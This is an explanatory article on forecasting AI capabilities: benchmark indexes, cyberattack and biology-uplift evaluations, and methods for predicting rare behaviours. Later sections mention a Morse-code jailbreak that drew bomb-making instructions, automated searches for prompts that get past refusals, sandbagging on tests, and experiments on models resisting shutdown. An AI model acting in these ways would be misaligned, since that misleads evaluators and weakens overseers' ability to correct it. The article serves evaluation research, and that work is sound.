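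Most methods also need models that show some sign of the ability, whether a rare success, a response to fine-tuning or a score slightly above chance. Proxy metrics come closest to an exception, since a model can match an expert's tokens without solving any of the problems. But Patel's team decided which metrics to trust by comparing them with benchmarks on which some models already succeeded.

If a smaller model never solves a problem, a forecaster can only set an upper limit on its success rate. After 100,000 independent failed attempts, for example, the rate is probably below 3 in 100,000. Suppose the rate is exactly 3 in 100,000 and Hu's law holds. A model 100 times larger would succeed on 0.02 per cent of attempts if minus the logarithm of the success rate fell by a tenth with each tenfold increase in size, and on 7 per cent if it fell by half. The forecaster can't measure how fast this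 logarithm changes without some successes at smaller sizes.

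## Whether smooth trends gave warning of dangerous abilities

Governments and AI companies have long measured two dangerous abilities, attacking computer systems and helping people with laboratory work on viruses. Both are named and testable, as the forecasting methods require. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so effective at attacking software that the company at first gave it only to selected partners and open-source developers. Researchers can compare its performance with the trends they had drawn beforehand.

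### How a benchmark index works

An index combines many benchmarks into one scale that covers a wider range of models than any single benchmark can. Ho and colleagues assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply the score rises. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. In this invented example, α is 2 for both benchmarks.

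| Model | Capability | Easy benchmark (difficulty 1) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| B | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| C | 3 | 98% | 50% |

The easy benchmark separates A from B much better than B from C, and the hard one does the opposite. If A had taken only the easy test and C only the hard one, B's scores on both would still let us compare them. With real data, a program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the published scores. The scores depend only on the gap between capability and difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero. Ho's team set the zero at the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark.

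The best models' scores have stayed fairly close to a straight line over time, although the formula includes neither dates nor training computation and so does not force them to. Epoch AI also publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. In September 2026, Epoch calculated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared two years earlier, and that the best score among models without reasoning training had risen by 6 points a year.

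Extending the newer line has worked over a few months. Epoch AI fitted it to models released up to June 2026, and it gives a score of about 165 for early September, with a 90 per cent range of 162 to 171. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 166, according to Epoch's Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee.

The older trend line was much less accurate when developers changed how they trained models. Extended to August 2025, it gives a score of about 138, which is 12 points below GPT-5's. The gap equals about ten months of progress at the newer rate. When Ho and colleagues extended their own index from September 2024, their forecast was also slightly too low.

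They also tried to detect such changes automatically, with a method that reports an acceleration when the slope of the line at least doubles. In simulations, it usually detected a real doubling within two or three months, but it also gave a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average when the trend hadn't changed. On real scores, the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024, a factor of 1.95, just below the method's threshold.

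An index also hides differences between abilities. GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall score, but Barry and Lee found that it trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering by 164 to 167. A model can therefore be on the general trend overall while being well ahead of it in one dangerous area.

### The trend in cyberattacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 leading AI systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It tracks hacking ability with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

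In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second, so a forecaster relying on these estimates would have roughly doubled their prediction for the following year within three months.

The February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Data from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks, implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both were well above either trend.

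AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a one-off departure from the trend or the start of a faster one. Its test suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest taking 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so on five. If a model passes nearly every task, testers can't tell at what length it would begin to fail.

AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task because, without the limit, the latest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The published trend therefore understates what models can do when attackers pay for more computation. The human times are also uncertain, since AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

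### Steps completed and attacks completed

AISI also tests models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, according to the initial results in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

| Model | Average steps completed (of 32) | Complete attacks |
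|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 |

Progress looks steady when measured by the average number of steps completed, because that score gives partial credit. Counting only complete attacks is all-or-nothing, like exact match, and makes the same progress look like a new ability.

In this case, though, the complete attacks account for much of the rise in the average. Mythos Preview's ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and the three complete attacks contributed 96 of those. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, not far above the average of 16 for Opus 4.6. This comparison is a little unfair to Mythos Preview, because it drops that model's best attempts and keeps those of Opus 4.6. Still, it suggests that Mythos Preview often got stuck at about the same stage as Opus 4.6 but sometimes completed the attack.

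The samples are also small. If the two models had been equally likely to finish, there would have been about a one in ten chance that all three successes came from Mythos Preview. Chance became a much less plausible explanation when AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed the first range in 3 of 10.

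The average number of steps completed was not enough for a forecaster to work out a model's chance of finishing. Suppose that every step is equally hard, that a model succeeds at each with probability p, and that one failure ends the attempt. The average number of steps is then p + p² + … + p³², and the chance of finishing is p³². Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which implies a p of 0.953 and a 22 per cent chance of finishing, but it never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22, which implies a 46 per cent chance, but it finished 30 per cent of the time. With ten attempts each, luck could explain both gaps, but some late steps are probably harder than the rest, and a forecaster would need to know which ones.

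Neither score measures what would happen on a well-protected network. AISI's simulation had no defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

### Whether Anthropic trained for it

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had a success rate near zero at turning software flaws into working attacks by itself. On one set of web browser flaws, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model succeeded 181 times. A month before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

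Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these abilities, and attribute them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If that is right, the abilities are emergent in the sense that nobody designed them, and forecasters should have been watching coding scores.

Some outsiders suspect that Anthropic used reinforcement learning on cyberattack tasks. Such tasks suit this kind of training because checking whether an attack worked is much easier than carrying it out. Anthropic also already had training environments for software engineering. The model improved most in hacking and coding, which looks more like the result of targeted practice than the broad improvement a bigger model usually brings.

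This is speculation by people without inside knowledge. It also conflicts with Anthropic's statement, unless the company doesn't count practice on closely related coding tasks as explicit training. But only Anthropic knows whether its statement is true, and nobody outside the company can check it without a description of the training tasks.

If hacking ability follows from general progress, its past relationship with coding scores is useful for forecasting it. If it comes from targeted practice, it depends on what a company decides to train, which past scores can't predict. Other developers could then catch up quickly without building as large a model. GPT-5.5's strong results soon afterwards are consistent with both explanations.

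### How far above the trend

Two months after the announcement, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent range: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (range: 1 to 5 months). These estimates are not independent of AISI's, because the index includes AISI's tests.

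A general index can miss such a lead. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 158.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, slightly below the trend of 160.1 for its release date.

Some commentators had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch found that this was because some of the published results came from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and many of the first benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models. The gap became clear only after researchers released harder tests.

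Epoch also distinguished between finding a software flaw and building a working attack that exploits it. Nearly all of the benchmarks measured the ability to build attacks, and Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in that ability. Epoch had no benchmark hard enough to measure flaw-finding, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 organisations recorded. The total was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May.

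That increase could reflect spending as much as ability, since Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in free use of its models. On curl, a widely used program that AI tools had already searched thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

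A third view is that Mythos Preview was close to the general trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, and the model scored above the trend on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index. But *Claude Mythos #3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the writer Ramez Naam converted these scores to Epoch's public scale and found no acceleration across the industry. Claude models had been consistently below OpenAI's, but now one was narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the comparison meant anything.

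Mowshowitz thinks the right test is to compare Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models, because it should share whatever weaknesses lowered their scores on this index. Mythos Preview broke the trend on that test, which he attributes to Anthropic having learned how to train a larger model usefully.

Mowshowitz also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who notes that scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose from 17 to 100 per cent in 18 months. Like Schaeffer and colleagues, Alexander attributes the apparent suddenness to the choice of score. Mowshowitz replies that all-or-nothing tasks are sometimes the ones that matter. He thinks people could have predicted that such hacking ability would arrive fairly soon, but that its timing and suddenness probably surprised even Anthropic.

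These judgements conflict less than they seem to because they concern different abilities. Mythos Preview can be near the industry's trend in general ability, seven months ahead in building attacks, and only modestly better at finding flaws.

### From a score to harm

Biology has the opposite problem, in that scores have risen but what people can do has not yet risen to match. Leading models already beat experts on benchmarks that test knowledge of laboratory procedures and troubleshooting. AISI also found that non-experts are almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

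*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices carry out laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, they worked without guidance on laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

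| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters, three core tasks | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result, three core tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
| Actual result, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The trial found no significant gain in the main outcome, which was completing all three core tasks. The difference in growing cells narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059), but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

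So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis they designed after seeing the results, they estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The AI group got further into the work but did not often finish it, so, as with the simulated cyberattack, the result depends on whether researchers count progress or completion. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. It was behind only on the last step of assembling DNA, for which the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials.

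Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading instructions. They also think beginners couldn't always recognise a wrong answer or knew too little to ask the right questions, whereas experts write the questions in most benchmarks. The problem was partly one of getting useful answers out of the models, but participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

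*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), by Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, argues that safety tests should measure this difference directly. They define uplift as

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without it

For the main outcome of the biology trial, U is 5.2 / 6.6, or 0.79, with a 95 per cent range of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold gain, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect large enough to cause concern, but it can't rule out a doubling. U also needs careful interpretation when success is rare. A rise from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000 is a fivefold uplift, and if nobody succeeds without AI, a single success with AI makes U infinite.

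Since large trials take months, Vaccaro and colleagues propose fitting a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. A developer could then estimate a new model's uplift without repeating the experiment. Fitting the formula would require many comparable trials with models of different strengths, and Hong's trial was the largest of its kind when it appeared. A formula fitted to mid-2025 models could also fail for newer ones, as the trend in cyberattacks did.

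Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case, because newer models have appeared since the trial and beginners will probably get better at using them. They also didn't test tools that check sequences or automate parts of the work. The trial is evidence about beginners in the summer of 2025, and weaker evidence about trained biologists or the models of 2026.

Test scores probably predict harm better in computing than in laboratory work, where a person has to do the work, because a model can carry out a computer attack itself and a test can record whether it worked. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a working attack by morning. This is an anecdote from the model's developer, not a controlled trial, but the engineers needed no manual skill.

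### What the public curves could have told a forecaster

In March 2026, someone with AISI's published and internal estimates could reasonably have said that hacking ability was doubling every few months and would soon outgrow the existing tests. Public evidence of rapid progress on hacking benchmarks supported the same broad warning. But those curves did not show that the next major model would be seven months ahead of the trend, or that models, which then almost never succeeded at building attacks, would do so routinely on some tests. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a seven-month lead would make AISI's time horizon about 2.8 times as long as forecast, if the lead applied equally to that measure.

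The errors also went in both directions. Extrapolating the cyber trend gave estimates that were too low for the next models, while the experts who forecast the biology trial expected AI to help beginners much more than it measurably did. A safety margin that covers only abilities arriving early would have helped with the cyber forecast but not the biology one, where the mistake was about how scores translate into human performance.

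The curves are more useful for estimating how long only a few companies will have an ability. In September 2026, Epoch found that the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, was six to seven months behind the best closed models on its cyber index. If that lag holds, an open model would match the April version of Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. It may take longer because Mythos Preview was so far ahead of the trend, but it could happen sooner if targeted practice is enough.

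## Abilities that nobody has thought to measure

In May 2023, soon after the Stanford paper on emergent abilities came out, its lead author, Rylan Schaeffer, concluded from it that people could perhaps stop worrying about ever-larger models being unpredictable. That worry was part of the reason more than 1,000 people had recently signed an open letter asking for a pause in large AI experiments. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) paraphrases Schaeffer on this point but quotes him directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most mental work as well as a person: "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

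The remark about AGI is easier to defend than the general reassurance, because a system approaching AGI would improve on hundreds of existing tests and someone would notice. A narrow ability might not affect any of those tests.

### Why a smooth score needs a named task

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that changing how a task is scored can turn a sudden jump in performance into a gradual rise. But this only helps forecasters if someone has thought of the task, found a way to grade the answers, and tested small models on it before anyone trains the large one. Otherwise forecasters have no earlier results to extrapolate from, even if performance would have risen smoothly.

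Grading can be the harder part. Ganguli and colleagues had a model write more than 3,000 imitation poems and found some impressive, but they had no formal way to score them. They warned that such abilities are likely to be hard to analyze systematically. CSET describes a trial in which teams with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks, and graders scored the plans. The trial took almost a year after GPT-4's release to design and run. CSET doubts that anyone could easily devise a continuous score that forecasts when a future model would make a significant difference in such a trial.

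A smooth curve drawn after the results are known is not a forecast, even when the task has a name and a score. In the case of GPT-3's three-digit addition, a forecaster could fit a power law to the smaller models' losses, as estimated in the section on scoring, extend it to 175 billion parameters and convert the result back into a score.

| Models used to fit the curve | Forecast score at 175 billion parameters |
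|---|---|
| 2.7 and 6.7 billion | 1.6% |
| 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion | 38% |
| 6.7 and 13 billion | 82% |
| Actual score | 80.4% |

The last forecast is almost exactly right. Someone who already knows the answer can choose that forecast and present addition as predictable. But a forecaster working in advance would have had no strong reason to leave out the 2.7-billion-parameter model. A forecaster who had trained nothing larger than 6.7 billion parameters would have expected the largest model to fail.

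### The experiment on predicting reoffending

Ganguli and colleagues cite AI Dungeon as an example of how an ability can go unnoticed until someone asks for it. The game used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for fantasy role-playing, but with the right inputs, players could access GPT-3's general abilities and get it to discuss any subject.

The researchers also tested language models on predicting whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, a task the models were not built for. They chose it because the harm would be obvious, and they thought nobody should use a language model for it.

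The data covered more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had used them to examine COMPAS, a commercial program that gives defendants a risk score. For each defendant, Ganguli's team gave language models 50 examples labelled with the real outcome, followed by a short description of the defendant that included age, sex, the charge and earlier convictions. They then compared the probabilities the models gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. In half of the tests, the description also gave the defendant's race.

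| | COMPAS | Largest model, race omitted | Largest model, race included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 66% | 63% | 63% |
| False-positive rate for Black defendants divided by rate for white defendants | 1.92 | 1.5 | 2.21 |

A false positive here is a person the program wrongly predicted would reoffend. A ratio of 1 would mean that false positives were equally common in both groups. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was nearly as accurate as COMPAS. When race was included, its false positives were more unequal between the groups than those of COMPAS, but it produced fewer overall. It wrongly flagged 30 per cent of Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 45 per cent for COMPAS.

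Accuracy rose with model size, and the ratio rose smoothly from about 12 billion parameters. Neither result depended on a sudden jump, so the developers could have extrapolated both curves, but only if they had first thought to ask a language model about reoffending.

The experiment is limited evidence for abilities that people can't anticipate. ProPublica had published the data, and earlier researchers had given the same descriptions to human volunteers, so the task was already familiar. The model may also have learned part of its method from the 50 examples. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that such data contains errors and biases, and that another measure of fairness showed no clear trend with size. They inferred that large models probably have many other undiscovered skills. This is plausible, but one experiment can't show how many.

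### What people found after release

Chain-of-thought prompting made very large models better at mathematics, but it became widely known only in 2022, two years after OpenAI published GPT-3. CSET uses this example to argue that testing a model at release can understate what people will later get it to do.

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from an April conference of more than 100 AI specialists, describes a more alarming case, in which a system consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release.

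Neither example is a wholly new ability. Testers already measured mathematics and knew that a model might have dangerous knowledge of explosives, but they lacked the prompts that improved mathematical performance or got past the refusals. An ability that nobody had even a general name for is harder to document, because people can record it only after someone finds and names it.

The Singapore document states that people often discover unexpected abilities, tendencies and limitations after a system is released, and that current tests can't rule out that a system has a given harmful ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, similarly concludes that new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, that testing before release can't anticipate every way a model might fail, and that safeguards may not protect against "unknown unknowns".

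These two statements carry weight because many specialists agree on them, but they are not independent findings. The Singapore contributors built on the previous edition of the International AI Safety Report and cite it for the claim about late discoveries. Neither document includes a count of how often such discoveries happen, or of how many involved abilities that nobody had tested for.

The 2026 report describes a study in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. The report also describes experiments in which models did worse in tests than in other settings, which researchers call sandbagging. A low test score might therefore reflect how a model behaves during the test, even when testers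 have chosen the right ability to measure.

### Whether one general ability predicts the rest

One reply to this worry is that abilities improve together. If a single factor accounts for most of the differences between models, a developer can expect a model with a high general score to be good at things nobody has tested. Ruan and colleagues found that one weighted combination of benchmarks accounts for nearly 80 per cent of the variation between models, and later studies have found fairly similar results.

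*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports 79 per cent for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, where every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the highest figure, 90 per cent, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also cites 66 per cent from an earlier study of 591 models. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports 80 per cent for 14 models and 950 measures, with the remaining fifth spread over many small components.

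Forecasts based on the general factor alone can be far off even when it explains 80 per cent of the variation on a benchmark. Their typical error would be 0.45 standard deviations, the square root of the unexplained 0.2. If models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is an error of 9 points, and about 95 per cent of models would score within 18 points of their forecast.

The 80 per cent is also an average over benchmarks. For example, if the factor explained 95 per cent of the variation on 15 benchmarks and 35 per cent on another five, the average would still be 80 per cent, but the typical error on those five would be 0.81 standard deviations. "The Rise and Fall of *G* in AGI" reports a possible real example, a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge. Some of its correlations are based on as few as five models,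 so this result may be due to chance.

Part of the general factor may reflect newer models being better at most things. Among schoolchildren of all ages, height and vocabulary go together because older children are taller and know more words, but a tall ten-year-old doesn't necessarily know more words than a short one. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for half the variation in the general factor. After Zhu adjusted for date, the factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The factor is therefore useful for forecasting as long as developers keep improving everything at once, but less useful when a developer trains hard on one kind of task, as some outsiders suspect Anthropic did with hacking.

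Zhu also tested prediction by hiding one benchmark at a time and estimating its scores from the other eleven. With the most accurate statistical methods, three factors predicted better than one, by about 3.7 per cent of a benchmark's variance. This gain is small, and one factor did better under another family of methods. The test was lenient because when Zhu hid one of the four benchmarks of paid professional work, the other three stayed in the data. Zhu did not try hiding all four at once, which would be more like meeting a new kind of ability.

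*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes a related hypothesis, that the kind of combination Ruan's team used fits its chosen benchmarks too closely and will carry over poorly to others. The passage that introduces this hypothesis describes a planned experiment to test it.

All of these studies use models' scores on a benchmark to calculate how well the general factor predicts performance on it. An untested ability has no such scores, so nobody can tell whether the factor explains 95 per cent of the variation in it or 35. The reply gives developers a reason to expect broad improvement and to test more widely when a model's general score rises sharply, but they can't use it to identify which untested ability has become strong enough to cause harm.

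### Whether the list of dangers is already complete

Another reply is that developers need to foresee only the dangerous abilities, which are few and well known. The Singapore document lists knowledge useful for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, along with psychological manipulation, AI research, and acting without supervision. There are a limited number of ways to cause large-scale harm, and people have studied most of them for decades. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models.

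This reply is strong but incomplete. Forecasters can apply their methods to any ability on the list that has a good test, and they can ignore harmless surprises, such as a talent for limericks. But most items on the list cover many tasks. "Psychological manipulation" could mean writing one misleading advertisement or deceiving a person over several months, and testers may learn little about one from a model's score on the other. Hacking was on the list and had a published trend, yet Mythos Preview was well ahead of that trend.

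The Singapore contributors also note that users can split some harmful tasks into parts that each look innocent. Testing each part would show only ordinary abilities, so testers would have to think of the combination to learn whether a model could do the whole task.

The list also covers only severe harms that people have already imagined. Predicting reoffending is not on it, although a court that relied on such predictions could treat thousands of people unfairly. Developers may reasonably focus mostly on catastrophic risks, but other abilities remain just as hard to foresee.

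### Searching for abilities automatically

Software can try far more prompts than human testers can, so it might discover abilities they would miss. One approach is to have a language model write thousands of requests and check the tested model's answers. Another is to adjust the wording of a prompt step by step until the tested model behaves in a chosen way, or to fine-tune it towards that behaviour.

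Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a search of this second kind can exaggerate the risk by finding a prompt so strange that no user would ever write it. It can also miss a behaviour because it explores the wrong kind of prompt or gets stuck before finding the best one, so a failed search is weak evidence that the ability is absent. Similarly, CSET notes that when human testers fail to get past a model's refusals, an algorithm may still succeed.

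These searches also start with a target, since the software needs some way to recognise success. They can find new ways to elicit a named behaviour, and might have caught the Morse code problem before release. A broader search could use one model to invent tasks, a second to attempt them and a third to grade the results. This might reveal abilities that no person had listed, provided the first model can generate the relevant task and the third can distinguish good answers from bad ones. Poems and plans for complicated projects are hard for both software and people to grade.

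Automated search examines a model that already exists, so it cannot forecast abilities before training. If it finds a dangerous ability before release, the developer can still delay the release or add safeguards, but by then the developer has already paid for the training run and has the model on its computers.

### Behaviours that are known but rare

Other behaviours go undetected even though testers know what to look for, because they are too rare for a small test to catch. A test set usually has hundreds or thousands of prompts, while a released model may answer billions a day. If a behaviour appears in one answer in 100,000, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of catching it. With 100,000 prompts, the chance is 63 per cent.

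Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, devised a way to forecast such behaviours from a small test. For each prompt, they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. If the model refuses a prompt 999 times out of 1,000, the elicitation probability is 0.1 per cent, and a single attempt would almost certainly look safe.

They then look at the prompts with the highest probabilities, because much of the risk comes from these. As a set of prompts gets larger, the worst one in it tends to get worse, in the same way that the biggest flood in a century is usually bigger than the biggest in a decade. The statistics of extreme values suggests a formula for this growth. If p is the highest elicitation probability in a typical set of n prompts, then

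−ln(−ln p) = a × ln n + b

where a and b are constants. This is a straight line, so every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same ratio. Hu and colleagues' law for success rates has the same form, with model size in place of the number of prompts. In this invented example, the ratio is 0.75.

| Number of prompts | −ln p | Highest elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
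| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | forecast |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would probably see no harmful answer. But the forecast is that one prompt among 100,000 will produce a harmful answer about 2 per cent of the time, so a person who tried that prompt 100 times would have an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one. In practice, the team makes the forecast by fitting a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

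To check the method, the researchers had a model write up to 100,000 prompts asking for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured elicitation probabilities on 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest one in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than that. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the true value 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the prompts instead of only the worst.

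For most of these tests, the team calculated the probability of one specific harmful text, which is quick because the model doesn't have to generate anything. This method ignores other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. They correctly forecast whether at least one prompt would succeed more than half the time in 75 per cent of cases.

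They also applied the method to choices such as whether a model would resist being switched off, using multiple-choice questions and 100,000 sets of background instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were usually close, with an average error of 0.05. But the error rose to 0.14 when no instruction in the small test had made the model choose the harmful option, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. They acknowledged that answers to invented multiple-choice questions might not match what a model does in open-ended use.

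The method assumes that the prompts people send after release resemble the ones in the test. But someone trying to misuse a model will change their approach when it fails, and other users will think of new purposes for it. The team also checked forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase, and a forecast that far out would be expensive to check.

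Each forecast applies to a single trained model, so a larger model needs its own test. A forecast also needs a yes-or-no rule for recognising the behaviour. An ability that nobody has named has no such rule, and so no elicitation probability to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release, so that developers could track the highest elicitation probability as real prompts arrive and correct the forecast when people start using the model in new ways.
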